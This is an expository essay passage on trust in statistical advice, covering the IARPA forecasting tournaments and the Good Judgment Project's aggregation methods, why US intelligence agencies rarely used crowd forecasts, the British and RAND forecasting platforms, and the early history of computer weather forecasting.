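How often officials follow a tool's recommendations is weak evidence of what they think of it. Esthappan cites a national survey by DeMichele and colleagues in which 63% of American judges said they always or often agreed with pretrial risk scores, while 79% said their decisions always or often matched the recommendations. So at least 16% of the judges regularly made decisions that matched the recommendations without regularly agreeing with the scores.

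Spanish officers may sometimes have agreed with the score simply because they would have chosen the same level without it. In Dane County, the judge matched about 70% of the recommendations without seeing them. There is no comparable published figure for Spain.

To find out whether officials trust a tool, one would need to see how their behaviour changes when its accuracy changes but the consequences of disagreeing with it do not. Spain may offer a different, partial test. According to El Periódico de Ceuta's *Incremento en la protección policial a madres víctimas de violencia de género*, the police protocol that took effect in 2025 abolishes the "not appreciated" risk level. A woman who would once have received that rating must now get a higher one, even if officers know the same things about her. If officers still accept about 95% of the tool's ratings in such cases, they were probably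 never very committed to the old ones.

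## What the intelligence forecasting tournament showed about accuracy

Spanish police officers and Polish job-centre clerks followed tools whose accuracy almost nobody had checked. American intelligence agencies, by contrast, paid for forecasts of world events from 2011 to 2015 and had a detailed record of their accuracy, because researchers scored the forecasts for every day that a question stayed open.

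The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the intelligence agencies, paid for the forecasting tournaments. Its Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) programme held four, one each year, and supported five university teams that competed to give the most accurate probabilities. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) reports that the questions covered more than 500 events.

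These forecasts came from people. An algorithm weighted and combined their answers, so an official who believed the result was trusting a statistical method applied to human judgement. ACE is therefore evidence about trust in statistical advice more than about trust in machines. (Whether language models can now forecast as well as the best people is a separate dispute, which *The copier line* describes.)

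One question was whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 1 January 2012. Others were about oil prices or clashes between China and Japan in the East China Sea. In the first two years, 199 questions closed. They had been open for an average of 102 days.

The tournament averaged each team's daily Brier scores, where lower is better, so teams gained by being right early. Suppose a question stays open for 100 days and the event happens on the last one. A team that said 40% for the first 50 days and 90% for the next 50 would score (0.6² + 0.1²) / 2 = 0.185, while a team that said 90% throughout would score 0.01.

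The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won the tournament every year. Popular Science's *How a US intelligence program created a team of ‘Superforecasters’* reports that by the end of the first year the project had reached the accuracy IARPA required for the final year, and that it became the only team IARPA kept working with.

### Training, teams and superforecasters

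The project started with 2,246 volunteers, recruited through places such as alumni associations and science blogs. They needed a degree, and were paid $150 for answering enough questions in the first year, however accurate their answers were. The researchers assigned them to training and teams at random to measure the effect of each. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the results.

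The training took about 45 minutes. It taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, and to average estimates when several polls or models were available. Teams of up to 25 people (15 in the second year) shared news and criticised each other's reasoning on a website.

After the first year, the researchers took 60 of the most accurate forecasters, called them superforecasters and put them in five teams of 12. The table shows average Brier scores from the second year on the doubled scale, where answering 50% to a yes-or-no question scores 0.5.

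| | First week of a question | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| In a team, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| In a team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Superforecasters were about as accurate in the first week a question was open as untrained people working alone were in the last week. People chose which questions to answer, so these averages may partly reflect easier questions, but superforecasters were also well ahead when the researchers compared scores within each question.

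The 60 superforecasters' accuracy did not fall back towards the average in the second year, as it should have if they had simply been lucky in the first. Their continued accuracy is harder to explain, because the researchers didn't choose them at random. They had proven ability, but they also had able teammates and a flattering title, and they worked much harder than anyone else, making 7.8 forecasts per question on average, compared with 1.6 in ordinary teams. In *Forecasting Tournaments*, Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) wanted to find out how ordinary forecasters would do if told they were gifted.

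### Combining five forecasts

A plain average of many people's forecasts tends to be too cautious. If a coup looks 50% likely, two forecasters might each find a separate clue that justifies raising the chance to 75%, or odds of 3 to 1. Someone who knew both clues could multiply the odds to get 9 to 1, or 90%, but the average of the two forecasts is still 75%. If both forecasters relied on the same newspaper article, though, 75% is correct.

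*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (2014) adds that random errors pull an average towards 50%, because forecasts near either end of the scale have more room to err towards the middle than away from it. Someone who should say 98%, for example, can be at most two points too high but many more points too low.

The Good Judgment Project's algorithm therefore pushed the combined forecast towards 0% or 100%, which researchers call extremizing. It also gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with a good record. The calculation uses log odds, the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), where p is the probability. Log odds are 0 when p is 50% and rise without limit as p approaches 100%.

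Suppose five people forecast whether a president will leave office by June. The weights below are invented, but they follow the project's approach.

| Forecast | Log odds | Weight | Reason for the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.1 | A month old |
| 60% | 0.405 | 0.1 | Poor record |
| 75% | 1.099 | 0.3 | Recent, good record |
| 80% | 1.386 | 0.3 | Recent, good record |
| 90% | 2.197 | 0.2 | Recent, average record |

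The simple average of the five forecasts is 71%. The weighted average of the log odds is

0.1 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.405 + 0.3 × 1.099 + 0.3 × 1.386 + 0.2 × 2.197 = 1.225

which converts back to a probability of 77%. The algorithm then multiplies the log odds by a number estimated from earlier questions. If that number is 2, the log odds become 2.45 and the final forecast is

1 / (1 + e^−2.45) = 0.92, or 92%

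None of the five people gave a probability as high as 92%. If the president goes, moving from the simple average of 71% to 92% improves the Brier score (on the 0-to-1 scale) from 0.084 to 0.006. If the president stays, the same move worsens it from 0.504 to 0.846. The move improves scores on average only if events like this happen more than about 82% of the time, which is halfway between the two forecasts.

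The multiplier therefore matters a lot. *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) proposed a formula with only one adjustable number, which reduces the danger of fitting it to quirks in past questions. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* acknowledges that extremizing has worked well in practice but raises concerns about relying on even one number that someone has to choose.

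### How large the margins were

Tetlock and colleagues report that the project's best algorithms beat the simple average of a control group of untrained people working alone by 60%, and beat the other teams by 40%. These percentages seem to be reductions in the Brier score, so if the control group's average scored 0.40, a 60% margin would mean a score of 0.16.

The best algorithms also gave the correct outcome a probability above 50% in 86.2% of daily forecasts. This figure is hard to judge without knowing how often a forecaster who always answered "no" would have been right.

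Better statistical methods of combining forecasts improved accuracy by about 35% compared with a plain average, while training and teamwork each added roughly 10%. Eva Chen, who worked for a losing team before joining Good Judgment, told Popular Science that her old team had concentrated on sophisticated algorithms, while Good Judgment had concentrated on people. Her account seems to conflict with these figures, but both can be right. Good Judgment's algorithm may explain most of its lead over a plain average and less of its lead over rivals with their own algorithms.

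Individual forecasters were well calibrated on the whole, but too slow to revise forecasts they felt sure of. Their forecasts of 100% were right only about 70% of the time in the first fifth of the period a question was open, and about 90% of the time in the last fifth.

A good method can also do worse than a bad one on a single question. In September 2011, IARPA asked whether there would be a lethal clash involving government forces in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters began at about 20%, roughly the share of past four-month periods with such a clash, and lowered their estimates as weeks passed without one. On December 11, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on the doubled scale, about as bad as saying 15% throughout, while untrained people working alone did better, at 1.31.

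### Where the 30% claim came from

The best-known claim about the tournament is that superforecasters beat professional analysts who had access to classified information by 30%. *Superforecasters* (Karvetski, 2021), a paper for the company that grew out of the project, puts the margin at over 30%. Nobody seems to have published a comparison that supports the claim.

The claim first appeared in a *Washington Post* column by David Ignatius on 1 November 2013. Ignatius wrote that the top forecasters had done about 30% better than the average for analysts who could read intercepts. He cited a participant in the project but did not identify any study.

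The study that people later cited was by Seth Goldstein, an IARPA programme manager, and his colleagues. It used 139 questions that ran from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, both of Good Judgment, point out that fewer than a fifth of them had closed when Ignatius's column appeared, so he must have relied at least partly on something else.

Goldstein's team compared forecasts from the agencies' classified prediction market with those from the Good Judgment Project's best algorithm. In the market, analysts used points instead of money to buy and sell shares in possible outcomes, and the price served as the forecast. The algorithm combined the forecasts of thousands of ordinary volunteers and a few dozen superforecasters. The project's Brier score, a measure of error, was about 0.15, which was 34.7% lower than the market's score of about 0.23.

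This is a real result, but it doesn't tell us how superforecasters compare with analysts. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022) reviewed the evidence and found that the volunteers did about as well as the analysts when both groups used a prediction market. A plain average of the volunteers' forecasts was notably less accurate than the analysts' market. Much of the 34.7% may therefore come from the algorithm, and nobody has reported how well it would have done with the analysts' own forecasts.

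*Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* supports this reading. Among the project's own volunteers, prediction market prices were more accurate than a plain average of forecasts, but less accurate than team forecasts that an algorithm had weighted and adjusted.

Goldstein's team also picked the winning algorithm after seeing the results, which usually makes the winner look more accurate than it is. That probably mattered little here, because several of the project's other methods were less than 2% behind.

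A later paper by Mellers and others described Goldstein's result as a victory for superforecasters, but in March 2022 the company confirmed that the study had no group made up only of superforecasters. Tetlock made a more careful claim, quoted in AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, that the project beat a prediction market of professional analysts by 25 or 30%.

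The market also may not have tested the professionals' expertise. Christian Ruhl, who has co-written a white paper on government forecasting, noted in the discussion of Arb's review that an expert on the Horn of Africa might have been trading on the price of the rouble. Even so, amateurs without secret information roughly matched professionals who had it, at least when both used markets. An agency that learned this might reasonably have started by trying the algorithm on its own staff's forecasts.

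### Analysts' reports and the classified market

Policymakers mostly get written reports from analysts, not market prices, and the reports usually express probability in words that readers can easily misunderstand. Mellers and colleagues recount in their 2019 chapter that in 1961 the American joint chiefs of staff put the Bay of Pigs invasion's chance of success at about 30%, and told President Kennedy it had "a fair chance". He apparently thought this meant better odds than 30%.

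Stastny and Lehner (2018) tried to measure how accurate such reports are. They took 99 forecasts from 41 reports with a reputation for high quality and rewrote each forecast as a question that traders could bet on in the classified market. For example, a warning of violence between two groups might become a question about whether fighting between them would kill at least a specified number of people before a certain date.

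Five experienced analysts then read the reports, with one to four of them answering each question. Each analyst gave a personal forecast before reading the report. After reading it, they estimated the probability it implied, leaving aside their own opinion, and gave a second estimate that allowed for recent news. Finally, they updated their personal forecast.

The market's probabilities were off by an average of 30 percentage points, and the reports' implied probabilities by 42. Traders had newer information, since each market question opened at least 13 days after the report was published. But when readers could take recent news into account, the reports' error fell only to 39 points, and the market's lead was no greater on questions with a longer delay.

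Neither source was well calibrated on these questions. Of 15 events to which the market gave a probability of around 70%, only four happened.

David Mandel, who also studies intelligence forecasting, objected in 2019 that the method did not measure the reports themselves. He reanalysed the data and found that the readers' personal forecasts, made before they opened a report, were about as accurate as the market. If single analysts could match the market without help, its success was little evidence for the wisdom of crowds. The readers' personal forecasts also had a correlation of 0.52 with the probabilities they attributed to the reports. Mandel suspected that readers had drawn on their own opinions and added errors while trying to guess what someone else meant.

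Lehner and Stastny replied that two forecasts of the same events should be correlated anyway. If someone predicts Toronto's temperature for each month and then copies a weather website's predictions, the two lists will be similar because summer is warmer than winter.

To allow for this, they compared the probabilities each reader inferred from the reports with other readers' personal forecasts. The correlation was 0.26, compared with 0.43 when both came from the same reader. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation it explains, so readers' own opinions accounted for roughly 12% (0.43² − 0.26²) of the variation in what they thought the reports implied.

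They also denied that a report contains one correct probability for readers to find. They had measured reports' accuracy as readers understood them, so any bias in how readers interpreted them helped explain the result and did not invalidate it.

The reply answers Mandel's point about correlation fairly well. It doesn't explain why the readers' own forecasts were accurate, so there is little reason to attribute the market's lead to its crowd. But policymakers also have to interpret the report, and in 22 of the 83 questions with at least two readers, the readers' interpretations differed by 50 percentage points or more. Some policymakers would probably have inferred badly mistaken probabilities even if the authors' private estimates were excellent.

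The size of the market's advantage is uncertain because only five people read the reports. Their average Brier scores ranged from 0.145 to 0.362, so the reports' apparent accuracy depends on who reads them.

The reports had some value beyond their forecasts. In 37 cases, a reader moved their own forecast away from the probability that a report seemed to imply after reading it. The reader's forecast became more accurate in 32 of those cases, which suggests that these readers learned something from the report's account of causes even though they rejected its conclusion.

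Other evidence is more favorable to analysts. Mandel and Barnes (2017), in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, converted the verbal probabilities in 2,013 forecasts from intelligence reports into numbers and found very good calibration, though the analysts were underconfident. Friedman and Zeckhauser, in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*, point out that American agencies did not systematically assess the accuracy of their own estimates. An official could therefore look up the volunteers' accuracy but had no comparable record for the agencies' usual reports.

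### Questions the tournament could not score

The tournament avoided the selective labels problem that makes risk scores in courts and child welfare hard to check. Everyone could see whether Berlusconi had left office, whatever anyone had forecast. The volunteers' forecasts were also unlikely to affect the outcome. If a government had acted on them, a correct warning of war might have led to diplomacy that prevented the war, and the warning would then have been scored as a mistake.

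The tournament had clear outcomes because it asked a narrow range of questions. Each needed precise wording and a deadline, and the longest in the first two years stayed open for 418 days. The scores are good evidence of how accurately people can forecast whether a leader will lose power by spring, but much weaker evidence of how accurately they can forecast a rivalry between two countries over 20 years.

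Steven Rieber, who managed ACE for IARPA, told Popular Science that forecasting also can't answer much of what intelligence agencies need to know, such as whether a country has a secret weapons programme today or why two countries might go to war. Warren Hatch, a superforecaster who later spoke for the company, said its forecasts add little when political decisions depend on classified information.

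Policymakers also care about questions that are too vague to score. Rieber's example was an official assessment that "friction will grow" as China increases its military activity around Taiwan. A forecasting team could replace this with several precise questions, such as how many military flights will pass near the island or whether a collision will happen by a certain date. Even accurate answers to all of them could leave a policymaker unsure whether friction was growing, because someone has to decide which events count as friction and how much each one matters.

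## Why intelligence agencies made little use of accurate forecasts

American intelligence agencies ran a classified prediction market for about ten years, and some 4,300 people made an estimated 190,000 forecasts on it, but analysts hardly ever used those forecasts in their reports. For *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*, Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022) interviewed 25 national security professionals, one of whom estimated that 10 to 20 finished reports had cited the market in total. None of the 25 knew of any attempt to include forecasts from the ACE tournament's winning method in a finished report, although the agencies circulated the method's training course.

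The agencies adopted the market, but there is little sign that they relied on it. Citations may understate its influence, because an analyst could look up a price and change a judgement without mentioning it. The person who gave the estimate thought analysts might have used the market more if its forecasts had been easier to cite under the agencies' rules for documenting evidence. Even so, one or two citations a year is very few for a tool with thousands of users.

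### A market without an owner

IARPA launched the market in 2010 with the office that oversees analytic standards for the Director of National Intelligence. IARPA develops new methods but doesn't run them once they work, so another office had to take over the market and get its forecasts into reports. The National Intelligence Council, which prepares assessments for all the agencies, took on the job and then handed it back. IARPA's leaders decided that running a mature system wasn't their job either, and the funding ran out in 2020.

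American defence officials call the gap between research and regular use "the valley of death". *A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods* (Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen, 2022) lists 14 government forecasting programmes that began between 1994 and 2021. At least 12 have ended, though some were research projects never meant to be permanent. The oldest, the CIA's Political Instability Task Force, was still running in 2022. It mostly uses statistical models of many countries to forecast instability, and doesn't ask analysts to record their own probabilities.

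The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's research agency, developed the Policy Analysis Market after the attacks of September 11, 2001, when the government wanted its agencies to share information better. Participants were to invest in futures on geopolitical events. The idea of people betting on national security caused a political controversy, and the agency cancelled the market in 2003, the year it was released, before anyone could have known whether it was accurate. The classified market that followed used points, partly to avoid conflicts of interest.

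### What the interviewees blamed

Samotin and colleagues held their interviews between June 2021 and May 2022. The interviewees had worked in government for a median of 12 years, in jobs ranging from regional analyst to National Security Advisor. The researchers began with five possible explanations, drawn from earlier work on technology, risk communication and bureaucracy, and recorded which ones each person's answers supported. One person's answers could support several.

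| Explanation | Share of interviewees | Typical comment |
|---|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics | 60% | Analysts gain nothing by using the forecasts, and no office is responsible for them |
| Lack of interest | 56% | Policymakers can't act on a numerical probability |
| Perceived efficacy | 48% | People don't know how accurate the forecasts are |
| Ease of use | 8% | Busy analysts have no time to try a new platform |
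| Lack of transparency | 8% | People distrust a method they don't know |

The top three shares represent 15, 14 and 12 of the 25 interviewees, so their order means little. The bottom two represent two people each, which is too far below the top three to be due to chance.

Some interviewees thought the forecasts threatened analysts' careers. In the market, a junior analyst's view could count for as much as a senior one's, and keeping score would show who had been wrong. Tetlock (2015) said in a public talk, *Superforecasting*, that senior intelligence officials had opposed the tournament and younger staff had pushed it through.

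Intelligence analysts had almost the opposite incentives to Polish job-centre clerks, who had to give a reason for rejecting the computer's answer. An analyst could ignore the prediction market without explaining why, but a manager might criticise one who cited it for relying on an unfamiliar method. Fear of blame can evidently discourage officials from using a tool as well as from overriding it, depending on what their colleagues normally do.

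Samotin and colleagues consider policymakers' lack of interest the most fundamental problem, because analysts would have a reason to cite the forecasts if senior readers asked for them. Many interviewees said the programme needed a "champion", someone powerful enough to demand the forecasts and preferably fund them. One suggested putting some forecasts in the President's Daily Brief, an intelligence summary, so that other offices would want the same attention for their own work.

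Another interviewee thought that a few stories about accurate forecasts changing a senior policymaker's decision would encourage analysts more than any rigorous study of accuracy. That is only one person's opinion, but it would explain why hundreds of scored questions made so little difference, since an average Brier score measures how accurate forecasts are, not whether anyone important will read them.

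Others didn't know about the track record. A former analyst said he had assumed the market's users were bored people without a real job. Another interviewee thought the agencies had tried too early, before Tetlock's 2015 book *Superforecasting* made the research widely known.

### Problems with the evidence

The researchers found interviewees mainly through earlier forecasting projects and academic contacts, and some interviewees then suggested colleagues. Horowitz, one of the researchers, had been an investigator on the Good Judgment Project. Almost everyone they approached agreed to talk, so refusals are not a serious concern. But people in forecasting circles may be more willing to blame the bureaucracy than the forecasts. The researchers acknowledge that their sample is probably unrepresentative, but say it is unclear how this would affect the explanations people gave.

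The question behind the percentages is a bigger problem. The researchers asked for the best way to get new crowdsourced forecasting initiatives past the research stage and make them permanent. This naturally leads people to talk about budgets, sponsors and responsible offices. It does not ask why they, or the officials they briefed, had ignored a particular forecast. It also assumes that such programmes ought to last, so a person who thought they were a waste of time had to reject the premise to say so. (The researchers did count relevant remarks made in answer to other questions, which helps a little.)

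The 8% for lack of transparency looks especially doubtful. When the researchers asked what should accompany a crowd's forecast in an intelligence report, most people wanted an explanation of the method, and several wanted to know who the forecasters were. Ciocca and colleagues, who seem to have drawn on the same interviews, concluded that senior officials were less likely to trust a forecast if they did not know why it came out as it did. One interviewee complained that readers struggled with probabilities given without reasons. This appears under "lack of interest", but it could just as well count as a complaint about transparency.

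The category of "perceived efficacy" has a different weakness, because it treats doubt about the forecasts as ignorance of their accuracy. Samotin and colleagues take it as established that the market was more accurate than ordinary reports. But the comparison they cite depends on how five analysts interpreted those reports, and the market was badly calibrated on the questions used. One expert also told Ciocca and colleagues that there had been "a fair amount of gaming" in the classified market. An analyst who saw little value in its prices may have been uninformed, but may also have had good reason to doubt them.

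### Why a policymaker might not need the number

One person interviewed by Samotin and colleagues argued that most important foreign policy choices don't depend on whether the chance of something is 20% or 40%. This can be true even if the policymaker understands probability and believes the forecast.

Suppose a government can move its diplomats' families out of a country at a cost of 5 units, and that doing so would avoid a loss of 100 units if war broke out. If p is the probability of war, moving them is worthwhile when

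100p > 5

which means when p is above 5%. A government that thought the chance was 20% would already have moved them, and a better forecast of 40% would change nothing. If the move cost 60 units, the government should leave the families where they are at either probability. The better forecast matters only if the move costs between 20 and 40 units.

Advocates of forecasting reply that governments usually have more than one option. Ciocca, Horowitz and colleagues (2021), in *How the U.S. Government Can Learn to See the Future*, imagine a national security adviser who learns that the risk of war with China has risen from 10% to 20%. The adviser might recommend moving forces, opening diplomatic channels or consulting allies. Each measure has its own drawbacks and so becomes worthwhile at a different probability. If enough measures are available, a doubling of the risk will probably justify at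 least one that was not worthwhile before.

This reply is good when a government can respond by degrees. It is less convincing when the choice is all or nothing, or when the government has already taken the easy precautions and would need near certainty to take more demanding ones. Samotin and colleagues also cite experiments in which the precision of probabilities influenced national security professionals' decisions. This counts against the idea that these professionals ignore numbers, although the numbers may not have improved their decisions.

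Most of the interviewees told Ciocca and colleagues that they preferred percentages to words, though one wanted them rounded to the nearest 5 to avoid suggesting false precision. American analysts have had official definitions for their probability words since 2015, but "likely" covers everything from 55% to 80%. It seems many policymakers would welcome a percentage in a report on a subject they already care about, but have little use for a separate list of percentages on questions somebody else chose.

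Policymakers usually want to influence events as well as predict them. Knowing that a friendly government has a 40% chance of falling doesn't help them work out what might save it. An ordinary intelligence report can include useful details, such as that the army is unpaid or the opposition has split. One of Ciocca and colleagues' interviewees wanted to know the evidence behind a forecast, including any evidence that lowered the probability.

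Forecasting platforms can collect reasons as well as numbers. RAND, an American research organisation, later ran one on which people wrote 183,752 explanations alongside 200,901 forecasts. But a busy official can't read thousands of comments, so somebody has to condense them, and neither the classified market nor ACE did this systematically.

### Questions that are easy to score

*Why I generally don't recommend internal prediction markets or forecasting tournaments*, by a former member of the Good Judgment Project, says that explanations that emphasise bureaucracy, uninterested leaders and ignorance are largely "self-serving". The writer often meets leaders who are enthusiastic about running a tournament in their organisation, and nearly always advises them not to.

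The main reason agencies made little use of accurate forecasts is that forecasting tournaments need players, and players want simple questions that can be scored fairly. These questions have a deadline and leave no room for argument, such as whether North Korea will launch a missile that flies more than 900 miles by a certain date. A leader wants to know how worried to be about North Korea and what to do about it. Some questions suit both players and leaders, but making a question fairer to score often makes it less useful to the leader. One of Samotin and colleagues' interviewees had a similar complaint, that forecasting tools were meant to make analysis "more accurate rather than more useful".

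Someone must also think of a question before anyone can forecast the answer. If no one suspects that a disease outbreak is coming, no one will ask how far it will spread, so a platform that only answers set questions can't give the warning an intelligence agency would most like to have. The former Good Judgment member recalls that superforecasters understood a great deal about Covid-19 early on, but that most of their useful advice appeared on Twitter, in private documents and in group chats. On this view a tournament is a good way to find people worth consulting, and its forecasts are almost a by-product. (The author was developing a rival service at the Swift Centre, in which proven forecasters write about one large topic, and admits to having an interest.)

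The Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence*, a proposal written for the administration that took office in 2025, supports forecasting but acknowledges that IARPA's tournaments chose questions that were easy to write and settle, at the expense of relevance to policy. It recommends that officials who will use the forecasts help write the questions, and that forecasters estimate the effects of policies the government is considering.

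Those estimates would be more useful, but they are much harder to check because of the same selective labels problem. Suppose forecasters give a 30% chance of a ceasefire if the government imposes sanctions and a 10% chance if it does not. If the government imposes them, only the 30% forecast can be scored, because nobody will see what would have happened without sanctions. Yet the government acted on the difference of 20 percentage points between the two forecasts.

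### Cosmic Bazaar and the RAND Forecasting Initiative

Britain had already solved some of these difficulties when it set up its platform, Cosmic Bazaar. According to INFER (2023), an American platform that worked with it, the government launched Cosmic Bazaar in April 2020 and the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment runs it. That official is responsible for standards in British intelligence analysis, so the platform had an owner whose job was to improve intelligence reports. The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021) describes civil servants, diplomats, police officers and spies forecasting Covid rates, or whether China would invade Taiwan by a given date.

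Cosmic Bazaar is unclassified, and its forecasters enter probabilities directly, which is simpler than trading shares. It ranks them by accuracy but gives no prizes. In its first year, 1,300 people from 41 government departments and several allied countries made more than 10,000 forecasts, and by February 2023 it had 2,000 forecasters.

Ciocca and colleagues suggest Cosmic Bazaar as a model for the United States, mainly because so many people take part. But the American market had more than twice as many forecasters, and analysts still hardly cited it. Finding out whether Cosmic Bazaar did better would require counting the British reports that used its forecasts or, preferably, the judgements that changed because of them.

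The Americans tried again with a platform that began as Foretell at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. In February 2022 it became the public part of INFER, which the University of Maryland's Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security ran with the company Cultivate Labs. The National Intelligence Council was backing crowd forecasting again, and INFER's organisers expected to open two more platforms that year for staff of civilian agencies, the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies.

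Ciocca and colleagues' interviewees gave, on average, a 74% chance that the American government would adopt a crowd forecasting platform within five to ten years. That deadline hasn't passed, but INFER's planned expansion probably contributed to their optimism, and INFER's successor has since closed.

That successor was the RAND Forecasting Initiative. RAND took over the platform with Cultivate Labs in February 2024 and relaunched it under that name in September. RAND (2024) reported 32,565 forecasts on 124 questions that year, and said that its 50 selected "Pro" forecasters had consistently beaten the rest of the crowd. Most of the users it described were RAND's own researchers, studying subjects such as Russian disinformation in Germany and China's ability to make advanced chips. The initiative also collected forecasts on possible crises for an unnamed part of the American government. RAND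 described how people planned to use the forecasts, but gave no example of a government decision that the forecasts changed.

In May 2025, RAND (2025) still described the initiative's aim as becoming the world's leading crowd forecasting enterprise on policy questions. The initiative later closed. RAND has left a read-only archive of the 298 questions it scored, out of 409 published, but the archive's notice gives no closing date or reason. Money for forecasting had become harder to find. According to a comment on *QURI is moving into maintenance mode*, an announcement by a small research group, the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving had closed its forecasting fund. The commenter doesn't link that to RAND, so calling it the cause would be a guess.

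The initiative ended with 3,433 forecasters and about 201,000 forecasts, roughly similar to the totals for the classified market. Both platforms could attract participants for years, but to stay open a platform also needs a customer who will pay for the answers, and participants' enthusiasm is a poor guide to whether one exists. The former Good Judgment member estimated that an internal tournament costs at least six figures to run, and much of the work goes into writing questions.

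### Fitting forecasts into existing methods

More recent proposals no longer treat forecasting as a separate activity. *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, RAND, May 2026) proposes building it into structured analytic techniques, the standard exercises that analysts already use to test their reasoning. These include scenario planning, in which analysts describe several ways a situation could develop, and red-team analysis, in which some of them argue from an adversary's point of view.

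For example, analysts might describe one future in which two rival states drift into war and another in which they reach a settlement. They could then choose early signs of each, such as a general mobilisation or the reopening of an embassy, and estimate the probability of each sign appearing within six months. Readers would see from the scenarios why the probabilities mattered, and could use them to help judge which scenario was becoming more likely.

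This should make forecasting less threatening to analysts, since it adds to their expertise rather than competing with it, and would give the forecasts a place in ordinary reports. But it wouldn't necessarily give analysts a reason to do the extra work. In Samotin and colleagues' interviews, 60% supported requiring analysts to mention a crowd's forecast and explain any disagreement with it. Opponents feared that analysts would comply only as a formality. Both sides may be right, because analysts could easily cite forecasts to satisfy the rule without relying on them.

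The RAND initiative also worked with Metaculus, a public forecasting site, on a five-step method called *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*. Forecasters, subject experts and the people who need the answer work together to break a broad question into the factors that might drive events, and concentrate on those that are both uncertain and important to the policy. This addresses the objection about 20% and 40% by directing effort to forecasts that could change a decision. But the initiative has closed, so an agency that wanted to use the method would again have to find an office willing to run it.

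## How weather forecasters came to rely on computer models

Computer weather forecasting had more committed backers than the American intelligence agencies' prediction market, which ended because no office would take it over. In 1954 the Weather Bureau (now the National Weather Service), the Air Force and the Navy set up a joint unit to develop computer forecasts. They kept it going through about three years in which forecasters had little use for its results. Forecasters later came to depend on computer models. Since 2025 they have also had to decide how much to rely on AI models, which learn from past weather instead of solving physical equations.

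### From observations to a forecast

A computer forecast starts with measurements from balloons, aircraft, ships, ground stations and satellites. These are scattered unevenly, so a program estimates the wind, pressure and temperature at every point on a regular grid. It has to allow for errors in the data and keep the wind and pressure in balance, or false waves would spread through the forecast.

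The computer then works out how each quantity will change over a few minutes. Suppose the air is 1°C colder for every 100 km farther west, and a west wind is blowing at 10 metres per second. In ten minutes the wind carries the air 6 km, so the temperature at a grid point falls by 0.06°C. The computer makes many such calculations at every point, treats the results as the new state of the atmosphere and repeats the process until it reaches the time of the forecast.

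A model's time steps have to be short, because its errors grow exponentially if wind and waves can cross more than one grid space in a single step. *Weather Prediction* (Shuman, 1979) gives the figures for an early model. Its smallest grid space was 150 km and the fastest signals travelled at up to 240 metres per second, so a step had to be shorter than 150,000 / 240 = 625 seconds. The modellers chose ten minutes, which meant 144 steps for a one-day forecast. With about 4,000 grid points and 100 instructions per point, a forecast needed nearly 60 million instructions, which took the unit's first computer 45 to 60 minutes. Halving the grid spacing would require four times as many points and twice as many steps, which is why forecasts have improved largely as fast as computers have.

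The last stage is to correct the output for the model's known faults and translate it into local weather. This stage came later than the others, and forecasters doubted the models longest where it was missing.

### Three years of disappointing forecasts

In 1922 the British mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson published a forecast he had calculated by hand. It took him six weeks to predict a six-hour change in pressure, and the answer was wildly wrong. In 1950 a group based in Princeton made the first successful computer forecasts. Each one-day forecast took about a day to compute. Yang (2025), in *The First Compute Arms Race*, says the group was partly lucky, because its simplified equations suited the weather of the eastern United States, and that the results raised expectations too high.

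The heads of the three weather services asked a subcommittee whether the method was ready for daily use. In 1953 the subcommittee recommended a joint unit but warned that progress would be slow and difficult. The unit opened on 1 July 1954, with each service providing a third of the staff and money. It first issued forecasts made by hand, but the heads of the services directed it to work towards computer forecasts.

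By mid-1955 the unit was twice a day running a computer model that represented the atmosphere at three heights. *Our History*, an official account by the unit's successor, the Environmental Modeling Center, describes the results as very disappointing and unusable by forecasters. In 1958 the unit replaced the model with one that was useful. The new model represented only one height, but it had a better numerical method, a larger area and an automatic way of preparing the starting state.

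The computer model predicted the wind only at a height of about 5.5 km and could not predict how new storms would form, though experienced forecasters could often infer this from the pattern of winds. By 1960, some of the computer's products were better than those made by hand, according to Geelhart's *Numerical Weather Prediction*, a history published by the weather service.

Several things made the early failure tolerable. No sponsor paid more than a third of the cost, and the subcommittee had prepared the sponsors for a long wait. Meteorologists went on making forecasts by hand, so the public did not have to depend on the computer while it was failing. Forecasters also had the final say, and in 1955 they could disregard a faulty computer-made weather map. Under Robodebt, a faulty calculation could go straight to a member of the public as a bill.

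Running the model every day also helped to improve it. Morone and Gillis, in *The History of Numerical Weather Prediction*, say that the daily forecasts could not compete with manual ones, but that producing them forced the modellers to find faults quickly and fix them. A research group could have chosen convenient cases and taken as long as it liked. The country had only one such unit, so nobody can be sure which arrangement mattered most. The sponsors' confidence that the underlying physics was right may have mattered as much as any of them.

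Other countries provide a rough comparison. Yang gives the year in which each got its first computer for weather forecasting and the year it began regular computer forecasts:

| | First computer | Regular forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 1954 | 1954 |
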